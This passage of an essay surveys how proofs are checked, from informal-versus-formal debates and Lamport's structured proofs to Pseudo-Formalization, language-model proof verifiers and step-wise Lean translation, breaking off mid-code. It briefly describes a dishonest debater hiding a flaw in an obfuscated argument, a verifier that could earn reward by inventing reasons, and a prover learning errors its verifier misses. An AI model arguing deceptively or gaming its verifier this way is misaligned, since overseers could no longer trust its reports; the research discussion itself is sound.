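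Knowing that an argument is wrong may not help anyone find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update* (2020) as the obfuscated arguments problem. They had run debates in which one person argued for a correct answer, another argued for a wrong one, and a judge had to choose. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument from claims that sounded reasonable, without knowing which were false. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the flaw either. A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime, although finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano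 concede that a judge might see through this example. For the physics questions in their experiments, however, they found no way to tell such arguments from honest ones, because almost every step the judge looks at is correct in either case.

### Why published mathematics does better

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for much of published mathematics. It describes a single checker who reads each step once, and it counts a proof as a failure if any step is wrong. Mathematicians have other ways to catch errors, and a theorem is often true despite a mistake in its proof. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper after finding a serious error in the galley proofs, and someone else proved the same result two years later.

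Barnes and Christiano make an exception for robust arguments, whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. A second proof can make a theorem robust in this way. If two proofs each have an 18% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are flawed is about 3%. The proofs have to use different methods, since two versions of one idea are likely to share its mistakes.

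Experts can use their understanding of a subject to check an argument as a whole. If they know why earlier attempts at a problem failed, they can ask how a new proof overcomes the same obstacle. Referees told Greiffenhagen that they become suspicious when a result seems too strong, when the methods seem too weak for it, or when a small lemma doesn't fit with what they know of the area. They then read closely until they find the problem. This can expose an error in a step that looked right on its own, though it depends on the experts understanding the subject correctly.

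A counterexample can expose a faulty proof even when nobody knows which step is wrong. The number 30,031 refutes the argument about primes, and Abel's series cast doubt on Cauchy's theorem long before anyone could explain the failure. But someone has to notice that the example contradicts the theorem. Abel's series was in print for decades and, as far as Hollings's account shows, nobody in that time used it against the claim that such sums are continuous. Many theorems also concern objects too complicated to test by example.

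Greiffenhagen's interviewees emphasized reuse most. Mathematicians typically discover mistakes when they try to use a result in their own work or prove it by another method. One editor described a doctoral student who had checked all the calculations but whose finished result could not be true. The error was in a published paper the student relied on. Another interviewee said authors themselves find errors more often than anyone else. Some prizes are paid only two years after publication, to allow time for errors to be found.

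It is hard to measure how well all this works. Most of the interviewees believed that serious mistakes are rare, and Greiffenhagen sees the stories people tell about exceptions as some support for this. But people can't tell stories about errors that haven't been found. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once said, partly in jest, that half of all published papers are flawed, and a 1935 book listed about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. Neither gives a usable error rate. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. They chose the papers for their errors, so the collection doesn't show how common errors are, but it confirms that authors find serious mistakes after releasing their work.

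These safeguards also depend on attention, and important results get plenty of it. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn papers came to light within a day, when many people were looking. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses can stay hidden indefinitely. A chain of reasoning that a model writes to answer one question may be checked only by a step verifier, and nobody will build on it later, so the arithmetic applies much better to it than to a famous theorem.

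## Is an informal proof an abbreviation of a formal one?

Mathematicians can usually expand a correct informal proof into a formal one, but the text seldom determines what the formal proof will look like. If an informal proof is shorthand for a formal one, formalizing it writes out what was already there, and a kernel that accepts the result has in effect checked the original argument. Otherwise, formalizing produces a new proof of the same theorem, and the original could still contain a mistake.

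### Rigour as routine translation

Many mathematicians hold what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane described an ordinary proof as "a sketch, in sufficient detail to make possible a routine translation". Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mathematicians, wrote that such a translation would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

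Neither explained in detail how the translation would work, so Hamami (2019) tried to do so in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*. He starts with a student who knows some basic facts and rules of logic. Once she has proved that *n* is even whenever *n*² is even, she can go from "*a*² is even" to "*a* is even" in a single step, as textbooks do when they prove that √2 is irrational. Over time she collects many such rules. To check a proof, she breaks each step into smaller ones until each matches a rule she has.

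The translation reverses this training. It fills the gaps, then replaces each learned rule with the derivation that justified it, until only the basic facts and rules remain. Finally, it rewrites these in a formal system. So a mathematician who has properly judged a proof rigorous has reason to believe that a formal version exists, even if she has never seen a formal system.

The logician John A. Robinson objected in 1997 that formalizing a proof often "has the feel of a fresh and separate mathematical problem". Hamami replies that calling formalization "routine" means that an algorithm could do it, not that it is easy. He concedes that whether mathematicians check proofs the way he describes is an empirical question, for which he has only indirect evidence.

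Jody Azzouni (2004) also ties informal proofs to formal ones. In his derivation-indicator view, an informal proof indicates that a formal derivation exists but is not an abbreviation of it. This would explain why mathematicians agree so readily about proofs that no machine could check as written.

Errors are another reason to prefer "indicates" to "abbreviates". As Avigad (2019) notes in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, mathematicians will credit a paper with proving a theorem even if it misstates a lemma, as long as the repair is minor. An exact expansion of such a paper would include the false lemma, so it wouldn't be a formal proof. But the paper can still be good evidence that a formal proof exists, because a competent reader can recover one from it.

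Avigad defends the standard view, but thinks its supporters have to explain how fallible readers can recognise that a long, error-free derivation exists. Part of his answer is that mathematicians write proofs in ways that expose mistakes. For example, they tend to state a lemma with as few hypotheses as possible, which makes a counterexample easier to find if the lemma is false.

### What the critics object to

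Many of the critics work in the philosophy of mathematical practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* describes this field as taking its questions from what mathematicians actually do. Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that a formal derivation can't capture everything valuable about a proof, because proofs also carry methods and meaning. In a later passage that Avigad quotes, Rav adds that a proof usually states that one claim follows from another without explaining why, so readers have to work out the reason from the meaning of the terms and their knowledge of the theory. He denies that a formal system can capture any of this.

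Avigad accepts that readers rely on such knowledge, but objects that "meaning" and "understanding" are too vague to explain what makes a proof correct. He also argues that if rigour had nothing to do with formal proof, it would be a mystery why formalization works so well when people attempt it.

Rav's point about value is easier to accept. A group of people had been working on a Lean formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions, and AI tools from the company Math, Inc. completed it in February 2026. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) quotes Avigad, who called the formalization on its own "close to worthless, since the correctness of Viazovska's result was never in doubt". The group had wanted to understand the proof better and build libraries for later work.

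Another objection is that the standard view leads to a regress. If a proof is a recipe for a derivation, it has to convince readers that a suitable derivation exists. Larvor (2016) argues in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians’ proofs secure mathematical knowledge* that the existence of this derivation is itself a mathematical claim, so it needs a proof, which would again be only a recipe. Hamami avoids the regress by having the reader first judge the proof by ordinary means and only then conclude that a derivation exists.

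Larvor also argued in 2012 that mathematicians' inferences depend on their subject matter, whereas formal rules don't. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the fact that if a number greater than 1 divides *n*, it can't divide *n* + 1. That is a fact about whole numbers, not a law of logic. Hamami treats it as a learned rule that applies only to whole numbers and has its own derivation. This answer seems right, since a formal library is largely a collection of such facts, each with a proof.

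Larvor objects that translating an argument into formal language turns it into a different piece of reasoning. Hamami concedes more here, replying that the standard view never required the translation to preserve the reasoning. He prefers to compare the translation to what a compiler does when it turns a human-readable program into machine code.

But a compiler follows a fixed procedure, so its output depends on the program it was given. People who formalize a proof can replace a step that doesn't work with one that does, and the kernel will accept the result. Their success shows that the theorem is provable, but not that the original text proved it.

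De Toffoli, a fallibilist, holds that a proof has to be something people can share and check. She thinks the main purpose of justification in mathematics is to let the community correct its inevitable errors. A 17-million-line Lean file can make a theorem certain without serving that purpose very well, because nobody can read all of it.

### An argument from a picture

Both sides can be tested on a well-known puzzle:

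> Dominoes cannot cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Each domino covers one white square and one black square, but the missing corners have the same colour, leaving 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

Anyone who pictures the board can follow this at once. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy posed it as a challenge for automated reasoning, and even stating it formally turned out to be awkward.

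In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Paulson describes an Isabelle version that is recognisably the argument from the puzzle. He represents each square by a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*) and calls it white if *i* + *j* is even. A tiled region is either empty or made by adding a domino to a tiled region it doesn't overlap. He proves by induction that every tiled region has as many white squares as black ones.

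The formal proof also has to establish facts that the usual explanation of the puzzle leaves out, such as that the board is finite. If we remove one black square from a board that extends forever in every direction, dominoes can still cover the rest. We lay them end to end outwards from the gap on both sides of its row, and the other rows are easy to fill. Counting colours therefore works only for finite boards.

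Another omitted fact is that a complete chessboard has equal numbers of black and white squares. Paulson proves this by showing that dominoes can cover the complete board, so the result about tiled regions applies to it. Most people looking at a chessboard would instead see that the colours alternate, or remember that there are 32 squares of each.

The standard view fits this example in one respect, because Paulson could fill every gap without giving up the main idea. But perhaps nobody had the missing derivations in mind. In Hamami's account, a mathematician who defends a proof may cite only what she worked out before judging it rigorous. Someone who simply sees that the colours balance has no earlier derivation to cite, so Paulson's proof supplies something new, unless the balance counts as a fact that everyone may assume.

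The picture also doesn't determine the definitions. McCarthy (2001), in *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory*, defines a domino as a set of two adjacent squares on the board. Sakthi Subramanian used a machine that changes state as it lays each domino. Paulson reports that his script is under 120 lines long, while one of Subramanian's is over 500 and two versions in the proof assistant Mizar are 300 and 400. All these proofs follow the argument about colours. Other researchers proved the result by exhaustive search, which shows that no covering exists but doesn't test the argument about colours.

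One response is to make formal proofs read more like prose. *Naproche* is a proof assistant designed for this, and *A Natural Formalization of the Mutilated Checkerboard Problem in Naproche* applies it to the same puzzle. In *Interpreting Naproche*, Carl and Koepke explain that the software turns simple proof texts into derivations, which they see as support for Azzouni's view. This shows that some prose can indicate a derivation clearly enough for a program to find it. But because the texts are simple, it is weak evidence about research papers.

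### Too many formal proofs

Another objection is that one informal proof can correspond to many formal proofs. Tanswell, in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, calls this overgeneration. Anyone who holds that an informal proof is correct because of the formal proof behind it has to explain which formal proof that is. He asks what would stop an informal proof from corresponding to one correct formal proof and one incorrect one.

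Hamami answers that the relevant formal proofs are those that routine translation produces, and that these are correct whenever someone has correctly judged the informal proof rigorous. This only helps if we already know that the informal proof is rigorous. Avigad sees the variety of possible formal proofs as an advantage, because a reader who can fill a gap in several ways is less likely to be wrong in thinking that it can be filled. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't help us decide whether the author's own way of filling the gap works.

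An example from DeDeo and Duede shows that Tanswell's worry is a practical one. In outline, it runs:

> Suppose there is a largest prime, *N*. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to *N* and add 1. No number from 2 to *N* divides the result, *M*, so *M* is prime. But *M* is larger than *N*, which is a contradiction.

DeDeo and Duede consider this proof incorrect because *M* need not be prime. Taken alone, the inference is invalid, like the earlier one about multiplying the first few primes.

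But this step is still under the assumption that *N* is the largest prime. If *M* were not prime, it would have a prime factor, which by the assumption would be at most *N*. Since no number from 2 to *N* divides *M*, *M* would have to be prime, so the step is valid.

The same words are a correct proof if the author remembers the assumption, but a mistake if the author believes that such numbers are always prime. Someone formalizing the text would naturally choose the reading that makes the proof correct, perhaps without noticing the other.

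DeDeo and Duede's main point doesn't depend on their verdict about this proof. They distinguish a "thin" version of the standard view, on which a correct informal proof requires only that some formal proof of the theorem exists, from a "thick" version, on which the formal proof must correspond to that particular informal proof. Lean can prove that there are infinitely many primes, but we learn nothing about the text above from this, because the formal proof might instead follow Euler, who used the fact that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

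DeDeo and Duede hold that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one only if it represents the theorem adequately and tracks the argument. Tracking means that each informal step maps to one or more formal steps, and the map preserves which steps depend on which. A proof can track the argument and still fail to represent the theorem. In an early Isabelle formalization of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, the reasoning followed the text, but no number satisfied its definition of "prime".

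### How closely do formalizers follow the text?

When people write a formal proof by hand, they usually follow the informal proof closely, because the work is too hard without a plan. DeDeo and Duede compare the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and similar objects, with its Lean version. The paper has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled results, or about 100 items when its numbered formulas and the definitions in its prose are included. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations. For the sphere-packing theorem, the unfinished formal proof written by people had about 1,362 declarations, roughly 14 times the corresponding count for the sphere-packing paper.

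These extra declarations make the correspondence easier to judge. The commands inside a Lean proof can be hard to follow, but each declaration states what it proves, so a mathematician can compare these intermediate claims with the paper.

Sometimes the informal proof gives less guidance. Formalizers have to work with the definitions in their library, which may not match the ideas in the paper. Visual arguments can disappear entirely. Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts, repeats an example from the mathematician David Bessis, who invites readers to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points. Their failure to do so convinces them that two is the maximum. A formal proof could establish this without the picture, by substituting the line's equation into the circle's and using the fact that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions.

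AI systems can depart further from human arguments. DeDeo and Duede mention that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, has produced valid Lean proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and that these proofs have no obvious connection to the steps a person would take. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no full informal proof for the Lean code to follow.

Taylor uses autoformalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct, and guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore the overall structure of a proof. He thinks people gain perhaps the deepest understanding when they lead the formalization themselves and meet Mathlib's standard, because they have to look for the best statement and the most efficient proof. That kind of formalization may improve the original argument instead of just writing it out.

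### What "this formal proof verifies that text" can mean

A Lean proof of a paper's main theorem can verify the theorem whatever argument the paper uses. To verify the paper's argument as well, someone has to match its steps with parts of the formal proof. Some translation systems are designed to preserve this match automatically.

DeDeo and Duede describe three kinds of evidence that a formal proof matches an informal one. The two proofs may have a similar structure, the formalizer may have worked from the text step by step, or one proof may help to explain the other. None of these is conclusive, and having worked from the text is weaker evidence when the formalizer is an AI system. A system that gets stuck on a bad step may prove the theorem another way, and unless it reports the change, readers can't tell from the finished proof that the original step failed.

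Even where the Lean statement exactly matches the main theorem of one of the OpenAI papers, the written proof could contain a mistake that the Lean proof avoids. A mathematician who only wants to cite the theorem can ignore that possibility, but one who wants to adapt the paper's method to another problem still has to check the written argument or find out whether the Lean proof uses the same one.

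## Can prose be structured so that checking its parts is enough?

Structure makes a prose proof easier to check, but the proof can still be wrong even if every part passes. The writer keeps ordinary language and lists, for each part, what it assumes, what it concludes and which other results it uses. A reader can then check the parts one at a time without replacing the author's argument with a different one.

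### Lamport's structured proofs

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has written nearly all his longer proofs this way since 1991. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, his first paper about the method, he recalls that he used to write proofs like everyone else, as a series of lemmas in prose and formulas. With complicated proofs, he lost track of what he had and hadn't proved. Programmers handle complexity by dividing a program into levels, so he began dividing his proofs the same way.

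*How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) demonstrates the method on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that if the derivative f′(x) is positive everywhere in an interval I, then f is increasing on I. Spivak takes two points a < b in I and applies the Mean Value Theorem, by which the average slope of f between a and b equals f′(x) for some x between them.

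Lamport points out that the proof never explains why looking at a and b is enough. It also doesn't show that f is continuous, which the Mean Value Theorem requires. Continuity follows from a result 36 pages earlier in the book. With both omissions repaired, the structured proof looks roughly like this:

```
1. Take any a < b in I. It is enough to show f(b) > f(a).
     Why: this is what "increasing" means.
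2. For some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
     2.1. f is differentiable from a to b.
            Why: a and b are in I.
     2.2. f is continuous from a to b.
            Why: 2.1, and the earlier result.
     2.3. Step 2 holds.
            Why: 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. f′ is positive everywhere between a and b.
     Why: the hypothesis of the theorem.
4. f(b) > f(a), as required.
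     Why: 2, 3, and b − a > 0.
```

In a structured proof, every step has a number and a justification that names the facts it uses. A reader who accepts a step can skip the steps nested inside it. The last step must be the statement to be proved.

The numbering also limits which facts a step can use. A step inside step 3 can cite step 2 but not step 2.1, because 2.1 may depend on an assumption that holds only within step 2. An author who assumes partway through that n is prime therefore can't apply the result to every n without visibly breaking this rule.

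A reader can check whether a citation obeys this rule just by comparing numbers, but deciding whether the cited facts justify the step takes mathematical judgement. Lamport warns that structure makes it possible to eliminate errors but doesn't guarantee it. By writing a structured proof, he had found a mistake in a well-known textbook's proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of sets. A mathematician who tried the same exercise noticed the mistake only when he typed up his handwritten version to send to Lamport.

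### How Pseudo-Formalization works

Structured proofs take effort to write. In his note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport reports that an audience of mathematicians was open to the idea but not ready to try it. Language models can now rewrite proofs in structured form, and Barkallah and colleagues use them to do so in Pseudo-Formalization, a method they introduced in May 2026.

A pseudo-formal proof consists of modules. Each module has premises, a conclusion and a proof, all in ordinary language. Two structures connect the modules:

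- The dependency graph has an arrow from one module to another whenever the proof of the first uses the conclusion of the second. The arrows must not form a circle.
- The inheritance forest records which modules share assumptions. A module can inherit the premises of a parent module, which may have inherited premises from its own parent. No module has two parents, since their assumptions might conflict.

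In the earlier example, a section on infinite series assumes that all terms are positive and proves that reordering them leaves the sum unchanged. In the new format, the reordering lemma inherits the premise "all terms are positive". A module in a later section can use the lemma only if it proves that its own terms are positive, which is impossible for the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯.

To check a proof, a language model first translates it into modules, with instructions not to repair mistakes or fill gaps. A further check compares the translation with the original and sends any discrepancies back for another attempt. For competition problems, the system allows three attempts, then continues even if discrepancies remain.

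The model then checks each module in a separate call. Each call contains the module's premises (including inherited ones), conclusion and proof, along with the statements of the other modules the proof uses. The model takes those statements as established, but must confirm that their premises hold where the proof uses them.

In the next step, calibration, a model reads all the objections and decides which are real errors in the original proof, since some may concern typos or come from the translation. The user can set how strict the model should be. Finally, the system repeats the whole procedure several times and accepts the proof only if no run finds an error.

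Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An earlier part of the solution proves that a certain set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. Lemma 5.1 then uses this result as if it were the stronger claim that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier result, but its elements have different signs.

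A reader of the full solution reaches Lemma 5.1 long after the earlier result and may remember only that the result was about signs. The model checking Lemma 5.1 had the exact wording of that result next to the proof that used it, and rejected the module.

### A theorem about length, not about truth

Barkallah and colleagues prove that the separate checks can stay short however long the proof is. Suppose a proof has *n* modules, no chain of inherited assumptions is longer than *D*, and no module's premises, conclusion or proof is longer than *L* characters. Then *n* calls to a language model of fixed size are enough to carry out the module checks, and the text in each call is no longer than

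*c* · *L* · (*L* + *D* + 1)

where *c* depends on the checking procedure but not on *n*.

The proof of this bound counts the text in each call. Each call contains one module, the premises of at most *D* ancestors and the statements of the modules it cites. A proof of *L* characters can cite at most *L* other modules, because each citation takes up at least one character. A single call that contains the entire proof gets longer as *n* grows, and language models tend to perform worse on longer inputs.

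The theorem shows that a model can carry out a given checking procedure with short inputs. It is not a soundness theorem, because it doesn't require the procedure to be any good and applies equally to one that accepts every module without reading it.

If every module check were correct, soundness would follow by the same induction as in a formal system. But here a language model makes each decision instead of a kernel with fixed rules, and only experiments can show how often the model is right.

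### How many errors does it find?

Barkallah and colleagues measured precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that are reported). In each experiment, they compared their method with a baseline in which the same model read the original proof and listed its mistakes.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built one set of test proofs by having three models from 2025 solve 80 recent competition problems and keeping 200 of the solutions. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. Under their strict rules, a step is wrong if it lacks adequate justification or depends on an earlier mistake. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

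Barkallah and colleagues tested Pseudo-Formalization on these solutions with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. After eight runs, both Pseudo-Formalization and the baseline had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution.

The 100 mathematics papers, which contained 109 errors that their authors later corrected, were much harder. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Pseudo-Formalization found more of them and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may be correct, because the papers may contain unreported mistakes. But the recall scoring was generous. If the authors had corrected Theorem 1, an objection to any step in its proof counted as a success, even if the mistake was in another step.

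The third test required the model to explain what was wrong. It used AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research. Two or three experts had refereed each proof. Barkallah and colleagues left out one AI system whose proofs were full of errors and every proof on which the referees disagreed. That left 16 proofs, of which 3 were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 errors.

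Here they used the stronger GPT-5.5 and let it search the web for definitions and cited theorems. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the baseline. More runs raised its recall to 0.71 but hardly changed the baseline's.

The test included only 24 errors, so the single-run difference in recall amounts to about three errors. The result agrees with the other two tests, but the sample is too small to show how large the advantage is. The test also included only three correct proofs, too few to estimate reliably how often the method would reject a good proof. Even the best recall leaves about seven of the 24 errors undetected.

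### Can a model judge a step without seeing the rest?

Barkallah and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the Hard2Verify solutions to find out which parts of their own method mattered. In one, the model graded each original step in a separate call with the whole solution in view. This improved precision but missed more errors. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the baseline's recall after one call.

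When the model was given only the problem and the step it was grading, both precision and recall were worse at every number of runs. After four runs, precision was 0.73 and recall was 0.61. The labels account for part of this drop, because a model can't identify a step as depending on an earlier mistake without being shown that mistake. But a drop is also to be expected with prose, since a step such as "so the sequence converges by the lemma" can't be judged without the lemma.

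The rewriting helped even without separate checks. A single call given both the original and the rewritten proof did better than the baseline but worse than the full method. Writing out the assumptions evidently makes errors easier to see.

Removing calibration hurt performance the most, lowering it below the baseline. This weakens the case that checking the parts is enough, because the calibrating model reads the entire original solution and the entire rewrite. It can overrule objections to individual modules and report errors that the module checks missed. The method therefore succeeds by combining separate checks with a reading of the whole. The theorem about short inputs covers only the module checks, since translation and calibration both require the full text.

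### How good are models at finding wrong steps?

Until recently, models were much better at solving Olympiad problems than at grading solutions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions graded by human experts. The model being tested has to sort them into four categories, from correct to incorrect. Barkallah and colleagues cite a score of 50% for Gemini Deep Think, the Google DeepMind model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the IMO. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%.

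More recently, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained a small step verifier and compared it with four commercial models that had instructions but no special training. The table shows how these commercial models did in October 2026.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench: every step label right | Hard2Verify: whole solution judged correctly | IMO-GradingBench: whole solution judged correctly |
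|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 85.5% | 83.2% |

The last two columns give balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and on flawed solutions. A model that scored 86% on both would accept about one flawed solution in seven. The IMO-GradingBench scores aren't comparable with the 50% from 2025, because here the models only had to decide whether a solution was fully correct.

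A closer comparison is possible on Hard2Verify, and it doesn't show much progress. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on the same measure in Pandit and colleagues' 2025 test, higher than any of the newer models in the table. The two tests used different prompts, so the lower scores don't mean that models have become worse. Disagreements about how much justification a step needs may also keep scores down.

LeanPRM-Bench requires more, because a model has to label every step of a proof correctly. All steps from the first error onwards count as wrong, so the model must locate that error exactly. The best model did this for about four proofs in five. The reference labels come from an automatic procedure that uses Lean, and some apparent failures may be mistakes in those labels.

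All four models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such proof. Some proofs are harder than others, and some of the reference labels may be wrong, but the overlap also suggests that the models share weaknesses, which would make a second model's check less useful.

One of the 26 proofs is supposed to show that a sum of quadratic functions equals zero at two different points. It stops at its nineteenth step, which only introduces a symbol, without finding those points. All four models accepted all nineteen steps. None of the steps is false, but the benchmark marks the last one wrong because the argument is unfinished. Lamport's rule that a proof must end with the statement to be proved would make the omission obvious.

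### Training a verifier for whole proofs

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge prose proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did at the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. During training, theverifier earned more reward the closer its score was to a human expert's.

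The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues trained another model to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. When they included this model's judgement in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

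They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. As this model improves, it may learn to produce errors that the verifier misses, so they kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. In the last two rounds, no humans labelled these proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the proof counted as correct if no examination found a confirmed problem. The labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. Still, a proof with an error that every examination missed would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

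For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote many proofs and revised them until one passed all 64 checks or it reached the limit of 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

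The human grading is good evidence that training against a prose verifier can produce correct proofs. On the problems the model fully solved, its proofs had also passed all 64 checks. But the three contests had only 24 problems, too few to estimate how often a flawed proof would pass. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the 64 checks were far from independent. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from one model was hardly better than a single judgement, whereas letting the model think longer about each solution helped a lot.

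### Which conditions for composition does structure restore?

In a formal system, valid steps add up to a valid proof only under certain conditions, and structured prose can meet some of them. Each module states its own assumptions and the ones it inherits, which makes the context explicit. This deals with lost hypotheses, forgotten special cases and lemmas cited in a stronger form than anyone proved, provided the translation is faithful and the checker compares the statements carefully.

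Structure also rules out circular arguments within a proof, because a program can test the dependency graph for circles without understanding any mathematics. However, a language model has to list the dependencies, and if it omits one that is part of a circle, the program won't detect that circle. The graph also doesn't cover other texts, so the student who uses L'Hôpital's rule to find the limit of (sin x)/x would still pass, because the rest of that circle is in a textbook.

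Structured prose lacks an exact check. A model judges shorter texts more reliably, but it can still be wrong, and the chance that at least one module contains an undetected error grows with the number of modules.

Structure also doesn't guarantee that a term keeps the same meaning throughout a proof. Barkallah and colleagues instruct the model to reject any proof that uses a term in two senses, but the model has to notice the change, and checking modules separately can make it harder to notice. Suppose a model divides Cauchy's argument about sums of continuous functions into two modules. The first concludes from convergence that the remainder is negligible when n is very large. The second uses this to show that the sum is continuous. A checker of the first module may let n depend on x, in which case the conclusion follows. A checker of the second may take the same words to mean that one n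 works for every x, as that module requires. Both modules then pass even though the theorem is false.

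## Can a prose argument be translated and checked step by step?

Yes, but the checks guarantee the argument only under conditions that no system fully meets. When an argument is written in structured prose, a language model still has to judge each part. Several research groups have replaced that judgement with a formal check, in which a model translates each step into Lean or a similar language and a program tries to prove it.

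Suppose every translated step passes. To conclude that the prose argument is correct, we need five things:

- The formal theorem means the same as the prose theorem.
- Each formal step means the same as the prose step it stands for.
- All the steps share one context, so that letters and assumptions keep their meaning throughout.
- Every prose step has a translation, and every translation passes.
- A checked inference leads from the steps to the theorem.

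If someone joins the translated steps into a single formal proof, the kernel checks that the steps share a context and lead to the theorem, and it rejects the proof if any formal step fails. A person or a model still has to judge whether each formal sentence matches the prose and whether the translator skipped any of the text.

Even a single step is hard to translate without the rest of the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that prose steps omit trivial algebra and rarely repeat what kind of object each letter stands for. The line *x*/2 + *x*/2 = *x* is true for real numbers, but a translator who sees only that line might make *x* an integer. Integer division in Lean rounds down, so for *x* = 7 the left side is 3 + 3 = 6, and the statement is false.

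### Checking each step separately

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, turned each step of a model's solution into its own Lean theorem. In one problem, the task is to find the original price of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60% discount. The last step of the solution concludes that the price was $36. The corresponding theorem states that if the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36. A prover can easily derive this conclusion from the two hypotheses.

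This shows that 36 follows from the hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses fit the problem. If the solver had misread "60% off" as "60% of", the translator could have written 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the step "the original price was $24" would also have passed.

Safe puts each step into one of four states: proved, translated but not proved, not translated, or exempt from checking. GPT-4o translated the steps into Lean and could exempt any step as simple and intuitive, although its instructions required it to translate all arithmetic. Lean does not check an exempted step, even if the step is wrong.

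Liu and colleagues obtained valid Lean statements for 30,809 of 43,652 sampled steps, or about 71% (their paper gives 72.2%). A prover, allowed up to 16 attempts per statement, proved 25,017 of these. A separate model judged that 80.9% of the statements matched the prose. If this rate also holds for the proved statements, fewer than half of the sampled steps were both translated faithfully and proved. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones would do better.

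Liu and colleagues treat these results as evidence about a solution, not as a guarantee. A small neural network converts the sequence of states into a score, which the system combines with an ordinary step verifier's score to pick the best of five solutions. For Llama 3.1 on 500 high-school problems, this gave 60.0% correct answers, compared with 58.1% for the best step verifier alone. At least one of the five solutions was correct for 70.8% of the problems.

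*HERMES* (2025) describes an agent that pauses during its reasoning to have steps checked in Lean. It typically doesn't check every step, but aims to check the critical ones, on which the validity of the solution depends. This saves effort, but the agent has to recognise which steps are critical. If it overlooks a step that amounts to 0 = 1, the other checks don't show that the solution is valid.

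Even if every step gets a check, the resulting theorems may not add up to a proof. Take this argument:

> Let n be a whole number. Writing n = 2k, we see that n/2 is a whole number. Writing n = 2m − 1, we see that (n + 1)/2 is a whole number. The difference between two whole numbers is a whole number, so 1/2 is a whole number.

A translator working one sentence at a time could produce this:

```lean
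theorem step1 (n k : ℤ) (h : n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ a : ℤ, n = 2 * a := ⟨k, h⟩

theorem step2 (n m : ℤ) (h : n = 2 * m - 1) :
    ∃ b : ℤ, n + 1 = 2 * b := ⟨m, by omega⟩

theorem step3 (n a b : ℤ) (ha : n = 2 * a) (hb : n + 1 = 2 * b) :
    2 * (b - a) = 1 := by omega
```

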